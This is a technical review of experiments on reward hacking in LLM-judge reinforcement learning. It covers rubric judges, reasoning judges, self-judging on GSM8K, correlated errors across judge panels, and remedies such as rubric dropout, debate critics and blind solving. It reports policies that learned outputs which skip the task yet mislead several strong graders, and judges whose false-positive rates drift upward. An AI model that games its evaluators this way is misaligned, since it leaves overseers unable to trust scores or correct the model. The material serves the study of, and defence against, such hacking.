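The policy was unusually slow to exploit the format bonus. When Wang and colleagues instructed the untrained policy to use the format, it did so only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A more capable policy would probably have exploited the bonus faster, so improving a policy can let it exploit more of a judge's flaws. However, a bonus worth half the scale is a very large flaw. The experiment shows how a policy responds to such a flaw but doesn't measure how often strong judges have one.

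### The same weak judge in other experiments

Yang and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, but they trained newer policies, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge. They trained on RubricHub prompts and tested on HealthBench-Hard for medicine and ResearchQA for science. For the 8-billion-parameter policy in medicine, the reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 points to 44. In science, the reference score fell about 22 points from its peak.

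By step 600, GPT-4o-mini accepted 87.7% of the medical criteria and Claude accepted 48.7%. The breakdown of their disagreements implies that GPT-4o-mini accepted 81% of the criteria that Claude rejected. If Claude's verdicts are right, the training judge had become very poor at detecting unmet criteria, though it rarely rejected criteria that were met.

The smaller policies were more overrated than the larger ones. Late in medical training, GPT-4o-mini's score was 50 points above the reference for the 1.7-billion-parameter policy and 40 points above it for the largest. At step 600, the judge's implied FPR was about the same for the 4-billion-parameter policy (83%) and the 8-billion one (81%), but the larger policy left fewer unmet criteria for the judge to accept.

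As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose Rubric Dropout, which makes the rubric less predictable. At each training step, the system removes a random fraction of the criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest. It scores all responses to the same prompt with the same reduced rubric, so their rewards remain comparable. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

Averaged over many steps, each criterion keeps its relative influence, but a shortcut that satisfies only one criterion is rewarded only when that criterion is present. A response that is better in many ways keeps its advantage under almost any selection of criteria. The researchers offer this only as an intuition about why dropout helps. A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together. If three criteria measure the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, all three are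 removed together only 12.5% of the time. Removing them as a block raises this to 50%.

The results also provide a good test of circular scoring as a way to compare training methods. These are the shares of criteria that each judge accepted at step 600 for the 8-billion-parameter policy:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | Medicine, Claude | Science, GPT-4o-mini | Science, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
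| None | 87.7% | 48.7% | 89.5% | 46.0% |
| About 30% | 88.8% | 51.5% | 88.3% | 51.5% |
| About 50% | 87.1% | 52.3% | 88.3% | 53.4% |

A developer relying on the training judge would have concluded that dropout did slight harm in science, and would have ranked the 50% version last in medicine, although it ranked first under Claude. Dropout reduced the decline in the reference score but didn't prevent it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. Block Dropout added a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, and dropping 60% of the criteria did worse than dropping none.

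Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, made the comparison across judges. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with the same rubrics but a different judge each time, and each judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. GPT-4o-mini then scored the policies on HealthBench. With the five main judges, the scores ranged from 29.6 to 33.9, compared with 25.7 for the untrained model. GPT-4o-mini's own policy came first by a tenth of a point. Because this was a circular score, the researchers regraded most of the policies with GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another family. They included a policy trained against GPT-4o, a sixth judge:

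| Training judge | Scored by GPT-4o-mini | Scored by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| GPT-4o | 33.5 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.0 | 29.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 29.6 | 28.5 |

The policy trained against DeepSeek now leads by 2.4 points. The policy trained against GPT-4o lost even more than the one trained against GPT-4o-mini, although it had not been trained against GPT-4o-mini. The two judges come from the same company and probably reward similar things, as related translation metrics do.

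GPT-4o-mini was also very lenient. In further runs that paired it with a DeepSeek model, the two judges disagreed strongly on about a quarter of the training responses, and GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of those cases. For example, one rubric required a clear statement that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow. One response argued the opposite, and GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5, while the DeepSeek model rated it 1.96.

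### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running a panel at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a sign of trouble that needs no judge. Their self-internalization gap measures how much the policy's writing changes when it can see the rubric. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sampled ten responses to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated the average log-probability per token of each response twice, with the rubric in view and without it. The gap is

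Δ = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it)

If a response averages −0.5 per token with the rubric and −0.8 without it, it contributes −0.3 to the gap, which is normally negative. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's writing without the rubric becomes more like its writing with it.

This is a sensible target because the policy does far better when it can see the criteria. The panel found that even the untrained model met 75% of the medical criteria by weight when it had the rubric. Without the rubric, the policy trained with the weak judge never got above 38%. Performance with the rubric also stayed high during training, so the gap did not narrow merely because the target got worse.

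The gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 in all four main runs. The two also peaked within 100 steps of each other, whereas the weak judge's score could not be used to decide when to stop training. In the medical runs with the weak judge, across all three policy sizes, choosing a checkpoint by the gap gave a panel score at most 0.13% below the best. Choosing by the training judge's score gave one 0.45% to 1.81% below the best. These losses are small, so the weak judge's score was less reliable for measuring progress than for choosing a checkpoint.

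A developer could use this signal to decide when to stop a run, but not to report how good the policy is. The evidence that the signal works also comes from the panel. Because using the gap assumes the rubric is the right goal, a policy that had fully absorbed a bad rubric would look ideal.

### Judges that had not seen the rubric

The rubrics turned out to be a problem in themselves. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the three panel models to compare the untrained policy's medical answers with those of the policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of the prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

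| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained against the strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The difference between a judge's score and the quality of an answer has two parts:

judge's score − quality = (judge's score − correct rubric score) + (correct rubric score − quality)

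The first part is judge error, where the judge misapplies the criteria. The second is rubric error, where the criteria don't capture what makes an answer good. A perfect judge would remove judge error but not rubric error. Overall ratings fell less with the stronger judge. In medicine, they fell by about one point with the strong judge and 2.3 with the weak one. In science, they fell by 0.3 and 1.7. But in all four runs, the untrained policy's answers still did better.

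The content of the rubrics suggests a reason. Criteria that reward a response for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require it to be correct or to leave something out carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Responses grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims, apparently because they contained more claims of every kind. Responses that met more inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of false claims. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing the rubrics would fix the problem.

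Training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge also led to long answers in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. On a test that cut responses off at about 4,000 characters, 97% of the trained policy's answers reached the limit, and it scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266. With room for longer answers, it scored 0.322 against the untrained model's 0.257, so the low score came largely from the limit. But the extra length may not have been necessary. Adding a length penalty to training with GPT-4o-mini cut the average answer from 3,869 characters to 1,815, and the score on the shorter test rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314.

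The judges without the rubric may not have preferred the untrained policy as strongly as the results suggest. They were instructed to pay special attention to false claims and to mark a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it penalizes the style that training had produced. On HealthBench prompts, where training lengthened the answers less, the preference was much weaker. The untrained policy won 57% of the comparisons that weren't ties, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. No doctors or patients compared the two sets of answers, so it is unclear which set people would have found more useful.

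A circular score from GPT-OSS-120B could support the claim that the 7-billion-parameter policy met more of the criteria than before, because it tracked the panel's score. A circular score from GPT-4o-mini could also support that claim, but not the size of the gain or the apparent progress late in training. Neither judge's score could support the claim that the answers were better. That would require an evaluation that doesn't rely on the rubric, because even an independent and more capable judge will favour the trained policy if it applies the same criteria.

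## Judges that reason before scoring, and policies that learned to fool them

GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in the rubric experiments, is a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps before answering. Judges that reason first usually agree with trusted labels more often than judges that answer at once, so they look like a promising source of reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies against both kinds of judge, then scored the policies with judges that had never supplied the reward. The experiment therefore tests both of the usual remedies for circular scoring, using a better judge and adding a second one.

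### Small judges trained to imitate a large one

The design follows the earlier simulation by Gao and colleagues, with GPT-OSS-120B as the reference judge:

1. The reference judge gave about 164,000 responses a score from 0 to 9.
2. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to predict these scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges, which went up to 8 billion parameters, first learned to reproduce the reference judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, a method called distillation. Reinforcement learning then rewarded them for scores close to the reference judge's.
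3. The researchers trained three small policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps on general user instructions. The policies started from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B.
4. The training judge and the reference judge both scored each policy's responses to 1,000 new prompts.

Early trials had produced responses crafted to get high scores, so the judges' instructions told them to treat any such response as very poor.

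Nearly all the policies got the top score, or close to it, from their training judge. A developer who relied on circular scoring would have concluded that every judge had worked and that the policies were almost perfect.

The reference judge gave very different scores. Its scores for policies trained with non-reasoning judges of every size eventually collapsed. Larger judges produced a higher peak and a later collapse, in line with the overoptimization laws. A KL penalty didn't prevent the collapse. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty weights, from 0.001 to 0.1, with the Llama policy and the 14-billion-parameter judge, and found similar reward hacking in every run.

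With the reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reference score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. By this measure, reasoning seemed to have solved the problem, except with the smallest reasoning judge (1.7 billion parameters), whose policies did worse and declined after a peak.

When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the high-scoring responses did not do the task and misled the graders into rewarding them. The Llama policy did this consistently in the more than 100 outputs they inspected. The late rise in its score was therefore mostly false-positive drift, which occurred in the training judge and the reference judge together. The researchers rewrote the reference judge's instructions several times to target this behaviour, but the judge still failed to detect it.

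### Agreement measured before training

The two kinds of judge looked much alike before any policy was trained against them. This table shows each judge's agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of responses, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The last column shows the trend in the reference score of the policies trained against that judge.

| Training judge | Agreement | Reference score of its policies |
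|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Collapsed |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Collapsed |
| 8B, reasoning without distillation | 86.0 | Collapsed |
| 4B, distilled reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, distilled reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The judge with the highest agreement was one of those that failed. Rubrics that the reference judge wrote for each prompt raised its agreement by two points but did not prevent the collapse. The 4-billion-parameter distilled judge had lower agreement than either 14-billion-parameter judge, yet the reference score of the policies it trained kept rising.

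The fixed set may contain almost none of the responses that a judge overrates, so two judges can have the same average agreement even if one has a weakness that is much easier to find.

Other experiments show the same mismatch on a smaller scale. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, saved one reasoning judge at several points in its training. A version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter judge did well on a fixed test but gave nearly the same reward to all four responses in each group examined, which left the policy little to learn from. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge of the same design gave rewards that differed more between responses, and it trained the best policy.

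Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found that a less accurate grading format can produce better policies. They had GPT-OSS-20B grade rubric criteria either as true or false or on a scale from 0 to 10. The scale was less accurate in all four settings they checked, but it led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons, probably because it produced fewer ties. The differences were small, and GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from the same family as the training judge, graded the policies.

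The two papers that discuss how to choose a judge for training, one by Raychev and colleagues and the other *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that accuracy on a fixed set isn't enough. The second recommends choosing the judge whose trained policy performs best. This is sound advice, but it requires a way to measure the policy that doesn't share the judge's mistakes.

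### A benchmark with another judge

Arena-Hard-V2 is a public benchmark in which a language model compares each response with one from a baseline model. In this experiment the grader was GPT-4.1, which was not used to train either the judges or the policies. The benchmark also uses different prompts and compares responses in pairs instead of scoring each one. By the usual standards, this evaluation is independent.

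The Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.6% on the benchmark's 250 creative-writing prompts:

| Model | Creative-writing score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against the reasoning judge | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (baseline) | 50.0% |

An 8-billion-parameter policy thus ranked above Gemini 2.5 and far above a 70-billion-parameter model from the same Llama generation by producing the same kind of misleading output. The policy scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's 500 hard prompts, which are mostly technical questions. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a Llama policy against an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared responses in pairs. This policy, whose outputs also misled the grader, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2%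 on the hard prompts, where o3 scored 86.8%.

A second judge adds less evidence the more often it is wrong when the first one is, so agreement among the training judge, the reference judge and GPT-4.1 may not amount to three independent pieces of evidence. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured this overlap in errors for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model picked the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56.

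Suppose two judges are each wrong 8% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of comparisons. A correlation of 0.56 between their errors adds 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92, which brings the total to about 4.8%. So when the first judge is wrong, the second is also wrong about 60% of the time, instead of 8%. Choosing judges from different companies doesn't reliably help, since Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between frontier models from different companies as between three Gemini models.

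Nobody had optimized the responses in that test against a judge. Training can worsen the overlap, because responses that exploit a shared weakness can become more common.

Errors that a judge shares with a policy can also inflate the policy's score, even if the policy has never trained against a judge. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. A judge that would give the same wrong answer as the policy tends to mark that answer as correct.

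### Why a more capable judge can be fooled

Training searches for any output the judge scores highly, and a policy can find one without being better than the judge at the task. Similarly, a person who can't write a good essay may still find a way to get a high mark from an automatic grader after thousands of tries with feedback. The argument for a capability gap was that a strong judge will recognize nearly every mistake a weak policy can make. This is plausible for mistakes in ordinary attempts, but less so for outputs found through training.

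The Llama policy learned to produce these outputs by training against a judge with 4 billion parameters. The outputs also fooled GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, even though the policy never trained directly against either model and both are much more capable than the policy and its training judge.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found something similar on school mathematics problems, where an answer key supplies the truth. The judges answered yes or no without reasoning and without seeing the key. Three of them had about 15 or 16 times as many parameters as the policy, which had half a billion:

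| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → late in training | Policy's accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% → 76% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% → 89% | 33% → 21% |

All three false-positive rates (FPRs) rose steeply, and the policy got no better at mathematics. The judges don't fully explain the lack of improvement, because rewarding this policy using the answer key didn't clearly improve it within 150 steps either. The increase in accepted wrong answers is still error drift. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, those with a more accurate judge had less drift by the end, while the size of the gap predicted drift less well. That is too few pairings to firmly separate the two explanations, but the pattern fits earlier results from Gao's and Mahmoud's teams.

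In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The policy started slightly below that and soon passed it. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less and less correlated with the answer key. Reward hacking developed faster when the judge was weaker.

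Their remedy was to add a critic rather than a second judge. A copy of the policy argued against each solution, and the judge read the criticism before deciding. The correlation with the answer key then lasted much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when the answer key itself provided the reward. But the critic also gave training another way to exploit the judge, which favoured longer arguments. In early trials, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, so they limited it to 150 words.

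### Whether reasoning was the cause

In the Meta and Yale experiment, a reasoning judge's effect on the policy depended on how the judge was trained, so the results don't show that reasoning judges in general train better policies or more deceptive ones. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning without distillation, policies trained against them got top scores from them but collapsed under the reference judge, just as with the non-reasoning judges. An ordinary Qwen3-4B that reasoned but had no special training as a judge produced only slight improvement under the reference judge. The judges whose policies kept scoring higher under the reference judge had copied GPT-OSS-120B's own reasoning and had learned to reason at length. A distilled judge that wrote only about 43 tokens of reasoning on average led to worse reward hacking than one that wrote 200.

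Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning makes the judge more effective. Another explanation is that the distilled judges picked up the reference judge's blind spots along with its reasoning, so a policy that learned to fool the copy could also fool the original. Both explanations could be true, but the second makes the high reference scores much less impressive. If it is right, the reference judge was a poor outside check because the training judge was partly a copy of it.

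Raychev and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They trained policies to write stories, using a 32-billion-parameter reference judge that answered without reasoning. Their reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set at every size, but training with the non-reasoning judge produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. After their ratings peaked, policies trained with reasoning judges lost 130 points on average, compared with 60 for the others. The reference judge had no written reasoning to copy, so the reasoning judges had learned from its verdicts alone. In that respect they resemble the undistilled judges that failed in the other experiment.

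In each study, the training judges that worked like the reference judge did better. Raychev's team similarly suggests that part of the non-reasoning judges' advantage may come from preferences they share with the reference judge. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings, it preferred the non-reasoning side in 42, little better than chance. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of reasoning either.

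Some evidence from other tasks favors judges that don't reason before scoring. In mathematics, *From Accuracy to Robustness* found that judges that output a score directly were substantially harder to exploit than judges that generate text. Zhang and colleagues compared judges that wrote a critique before the verdict, after it or not at all. Writing the critique afterwards gave the best policy, or tied for the best, in 12 of 16 comparisons, even though a critique written then can't have informed the verdict. Their policies were small, however, and many of the differences were slight. Developers shouldn't rely on whether a judge reasons to predict how well it resists exploitation.

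Only policies that started from Llama came close to the top of Arena-Hard, and those that started from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 scored lower. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the starting models. The result proves that a small policy can fool three judges at once, but it doesn't establish how often ordinary training would produce such a policy.

### Reading the outputs

A person reading the Llama policy's responses would have seen at once that they didn't do the task. This check takes little effort, and it revealed what GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 had both missed. The reader only has to notice whether a response attempts what the user asked for, and doesn't need to be a better writer than the policy.

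A small random sample is enough to find an exploit that is common. If the exploit appears in 5% of outputs, reading 59 of them gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. At 1%, the same chance requires reading 299. The sample has to come from the final policy, because the reference score in this experiment rose sharply only after at least 700 steps, and outputs from step 300 might have looked normal.

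A reader who skims can easily miss subtler errors. In one of Wang's examples, the policy has to work out how many pictures three children drew in total. Its solution correctly finds that they drew 5, 8 and 28, but adds these up to 31 instead of 41, and the Qwen2.5-7B judge accepted it. To catch such errors in mathematics, the reader has to check the work or use an answer key, and for medical advice the reader may need to be a doctor.

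Some problems become visible only when a person reads many outputs together. In one story-writing run, Raychev and colleagues checked outputs from the non-reasoning judge's best policy and found that 94% of them began with the same line. A judge comparing two stories at a time can't detect this repetition across prompts, which anyone who reads ten of the stories in a row will notice.

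## A model trained on its own verdicts in school mathematics

The judges in Wang's experiment had about 15 times as many parameters as the policy they graded. Some developers instead use one model as both policy and judge, which requires no second model and no labels. The capability gap is then zero. Zhou studied this arrangement on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems whose answers are whole numbers, so a program can check them against an answer key.

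### An answer key hidden from the judge

The main experiment used Qwen3-4B in both roles. Each round of training had three steps:

1. The model writes four answers to each of 128 questions.
2. The same model, with instructions to act as a strict grader, scores each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the key. A score of 0.5 or more counts as acceptance.
3. Where the judge accepted one answer to a question and rejected another, direct preference optimization makes the accepted one more likely and the rejected one less likely.

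After two rounds, Zhou ran a hidden-answer audit. The policy answered 1,319 new questions, the judge scored the answers, and a program compared them with the answer key, which had never appeared in a prompt or affected the reward. Averaged over three runs, the judge's pass rate (the circular score) had risen 22 points, from 71.6% to 93.8%, while true accuracy had gone from 20.9% to 20.2%.

Most of the final gap of 74 points was there before training, because the untrained model already accepted 65% of its own wrong answers. In the run for which Zhou gives detailed error rates, the false-positive rate (FPR) rose to 91% and the true-positive rate (TPR) stayed near 96%. By the formula for splitting a rise in the score, false-positive drift added about 20 points in that run, and the other terms summed to roughly zero. The wrong answers the judge accepted after training were shorter on average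 than those it accepted before, and were neatly laid out with mistakes in the arithmetic.

The judge was instructed to solve the problem independently, but it had only 256 tokens for its scores and a short explanation, which left little room to work out a solution.

### Accuracy held down on purpose

Qwen3-4B can solve about 93% of these problems when it reasons at length. Zhou kept the policy near 20% by turning off its reasoning mode and requiring a fixed answer format. This left many wrong answers for the judge to accept, so the 74-point gap comes from a deliberate stress test and isn't a forecast for ordinary training.

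In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded the policy using the answer key and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy rose by about 3 points, and the gap between the judge's score and true accuracy changed by less than one point. When the judge provided the reward instead, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's verdicts. But this policy improved very little even with a perfect reward, so the experiment can't show how much a policy with more to gain would learn from its own verdicts.

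Self-judging doesn't always inflate the score. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two. Llama-3.1-8B, which accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, showed a weaker effect.

Since a judge can wrongly accept only wrong answers, the gap between its pass rate and the policy's true accuracy, a, can't exceed 1 − a. Zhou compared this ceiling with the gap after training in several settings:

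| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 91% |
| 8B model, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93% |
| 4B model, reasoning allowed | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54% |
| 4B model, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | not reported |

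On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions that people often get wrong, the judge slightly understated accuracy, and Zhou found no sign of exploitation.

The third row is less reassuring than its small gap suggests. The judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. If accuracy stayed at 83.6%, the judge's score was about 92%, so a reader would have thought that the policy was wrong 8% of the time when the real figure was 16%. (This result comes from a single run.)

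Small gains are also harder to trust at high accuracy than the ceiling implies. A hypothetical policy that is right 90% of the time scores 93% with a judge that accepts every right answer and 30% of wrong ones. If the score later rises to 96%, the policy's accuracy may have risen to 94.3%, or it may have stayed at 90% while the judge's FPR doubled to 60%. High accuracy limits how wrong the score can be, but developers of an accurate policy are usually trying to measure a gain of a few points, which is no larger than the possible error.

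Making the policy and judge larger together didn't solve the problem while reasoning was suppressed. On a 128-question test, self-judged models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters ended with gaps of 53 to 64 points between score and accuracy. The largest model had a score of 92% and an accuracy of 39%.

### The same errors in front of other judges

A developer might try to catch these errors with another model. Zhou scored the answers from one of the three runs with four judges that had not been used in training. The panel in the last row consists of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, and it accepts an answer only if all three accept it.

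| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Right answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (training judge) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 96.4% → 96.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 94.5% → 93.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 94.6% → 93.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 75.0% → 65.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 97.1% → 96.9% |
| Panel of three families | 43.8% → 55.2% | 74.9% → 63.8% |

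Every judge's FPR rose, even though the policy hadn't been trained against the other four. The panel, which accepted an answer only if all three model families approved it, did hardly better than Llama alone. Across all three runs, it accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers. From the figures in the table, about 31% of the answers that the panel accepted were right before training, and only 22% were afterwards. A random answer had a 20% chance of being right, so after training the panel's approval was almost worthless as evidence.

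The errors transferred less well to other families. FPRs rose by 20 to 25 points for the larger Qwen judges, compared with 9 for Llama and 15 for Gemma. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across 37 models, with judges accepting more wrong answers from models whose solutions resemble their own. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family. Self-checking helped least, perhaps because recent reasoning models already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions.

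Lu and colleagues didn't optimize any outputs against a judge, so their results support choosing a judge from another family but don't show that its advantage persists after training. In Zhou's experiments, the advantage persisted only in part, and a Qwen policy trained against a Llama judge still ended with a gap of 40 points.

### Why adding judges helps so little

Zhou's explanation is that judges without an answer key all respond largely to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the convincing ones and 10% of the others. Each judge then has an FPR of 50%. If their errors were independent, all three would accept a wrong answer 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. Instead, they all accept it (0.9³ + 0.1³)/2 = 36.5% of the time, because they tend to be wrong about the same answers. If training makes every wrong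 answer convincing, this figure roughly doubles to 0.9³ = 72.9%, and a majority vote would accept 97.2% of wrong answers.

More generally, let s be how plausible a wrong answer looks and qᵢ(s) the probability that judge i accepts it. If every qᵢ rises with s and the judges are otherwise independent, then

FPR of a unanimous panel = average of q₁(s)·q₂(s)·q₃(s) ≥ FPR₁·FPR₂·FPR₃

Zhou proves that the same weakness affects every voting rule in which an extra vote to accept can never turn acceptance into rejection. Under any such rule, making wrong answers more plausible can't lower the panel's false positive rate. The proof doesn't cover a judge that responds to something other than plausibility, such as the result of running the code it is grading.

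The measurements are consistent with this explanation, though correlation between the judges accounts for only part of the panel's failure. Before training, the panel unanimously accepted 44% of wrong answers, while independent judges with the same FPRs would have accepted 24%. After training, the panel accepted 55%, and independent judges would have accepted 47%. Even independent judges would then have made a poor panel, because training had raised every judge's FPR.

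Zhou also used the unanimous panel as the reward. The share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy didn't change. Training against more judges also made wrong answers more convincing to a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel, which went from accepting 56% of them to 85%.

Hossain and colleagues calculate that n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ provide as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. The researchers made ten judges by giving each of five open models two different prompts. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.206, so the ten provided as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 4.9.

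Mixing strong and weak judges adds more independent evidence because their errors overlap less. Adding five small open models to six frontier ones raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a panel of just three of the frontier models was right 93.3% of the time and the mixed panel 91.5%, so the extra independence didn't make up for the weaker models' mistakes.

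### Answering before judging

A remedy that works much better on GSM8K is to make the judge solve the problem before it assesses the policy's answer. The idea goes back at least to Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reported that wrong answers could mislead GPT-4 even on problems it solved correctly when asked separately. In 20 comparisons on ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct 14 times. When told to solve the problem first, with the answers in view, it made this error six times, often because it copied a mistake from those answers. When it wrote its own solution in a separate step and used it as a reference, it made the error three times.

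Zhou compared similar methods on answers from the trained policy:

- **Recompute.** The judge sees the answer, with instructions to solve the problem itself and to reject if uncertain. It accepted 71.9% of wrong answers.
- **Commit first.** The judge must write down its own answer before making any comparison, though the policy's answer remains visible. It accepts only an exact match. It accepted 1.2% of wrong answers.
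- **Solve blind.** The judge solves the problem without seeing the policy's answer, and the answer passes if the two match. On the full test set, this also accepted about 1% of wrong answers, along with 97% of right ones.

The first two results come from a 128-question test, so 1.2% is probably a single wrong answer. Zhou concludes that the important difference is whether the judge commits to an answer of its own, but extra reasoning may have helped in some tests. In the Gemma experiment, the blind solver had 2,048 tokens and its reasoning mode turned on, while the ordinary judge had 256 tokens.

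Blind solving also worked as a training reward. In three runs with Qwen3-4B, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, before or after training. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, and it had changed little with the answer key. Blind solving therefore kept the judge from rewarding wrong answers but did not improve the policy.

There is a simple reason for the low FPR. If the judge reaches its own answer independently and accepts only a match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Therefore

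FPR ≤ 1 − (the judge's accuracy on the problems the policy gets wrong)

Zhou puts this ceiling at 7%, since solving accuracy was 93%. The observed FPR was lower because two wrong answers to a word problem usually differ. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers would always be the same, so the FPR would equal the ceiling.

The bound is also a test of independence. The recompute judge's FPR of 71.9% is far above 7%, so its "own" solutions can't have been independent of the answers it was checking.

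### When the judge misses the same problems

The accuracy in the bound is the judge's accuracy on the problems the policy gets wrong, which can be much lower than its overall accuracy. The difference hardly mattered in Zhou's main experiment, because the policy missed about 80% of the questions. Even if all the judge's errors fell among those questions, the ceiling would have been 7/80, or about 9%.

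Near parity it matters a great deal. In an invented example, the policy gets 90 of 100 problems right. The judge gets 93 right, and all seven of its errors are among the ten problems that the policy misses. It therefore solves 93% of problems overall but only 30% of those the policy still gets wrong, and the ceiling on its FPR is 0.70, not 0.07. The same calculation for policies of different accuracy gives the worst case for a judge that solves 93% overall:

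| Policy's accuracy | Problems it misses | Ceiling on the FPR, if all the judge's errors fall among them |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 14% |
| 80% | 20% | 35% |
| 90% | 10% | 70% |
| 93% | 7% | 100% |

The score itself can still be at most seven points too high, because the judge can accept a wrong answer only on a problem it also gets wrong. But in the 90% row, an error that large could mean the judge misses most of the policy's remaining mistakes.

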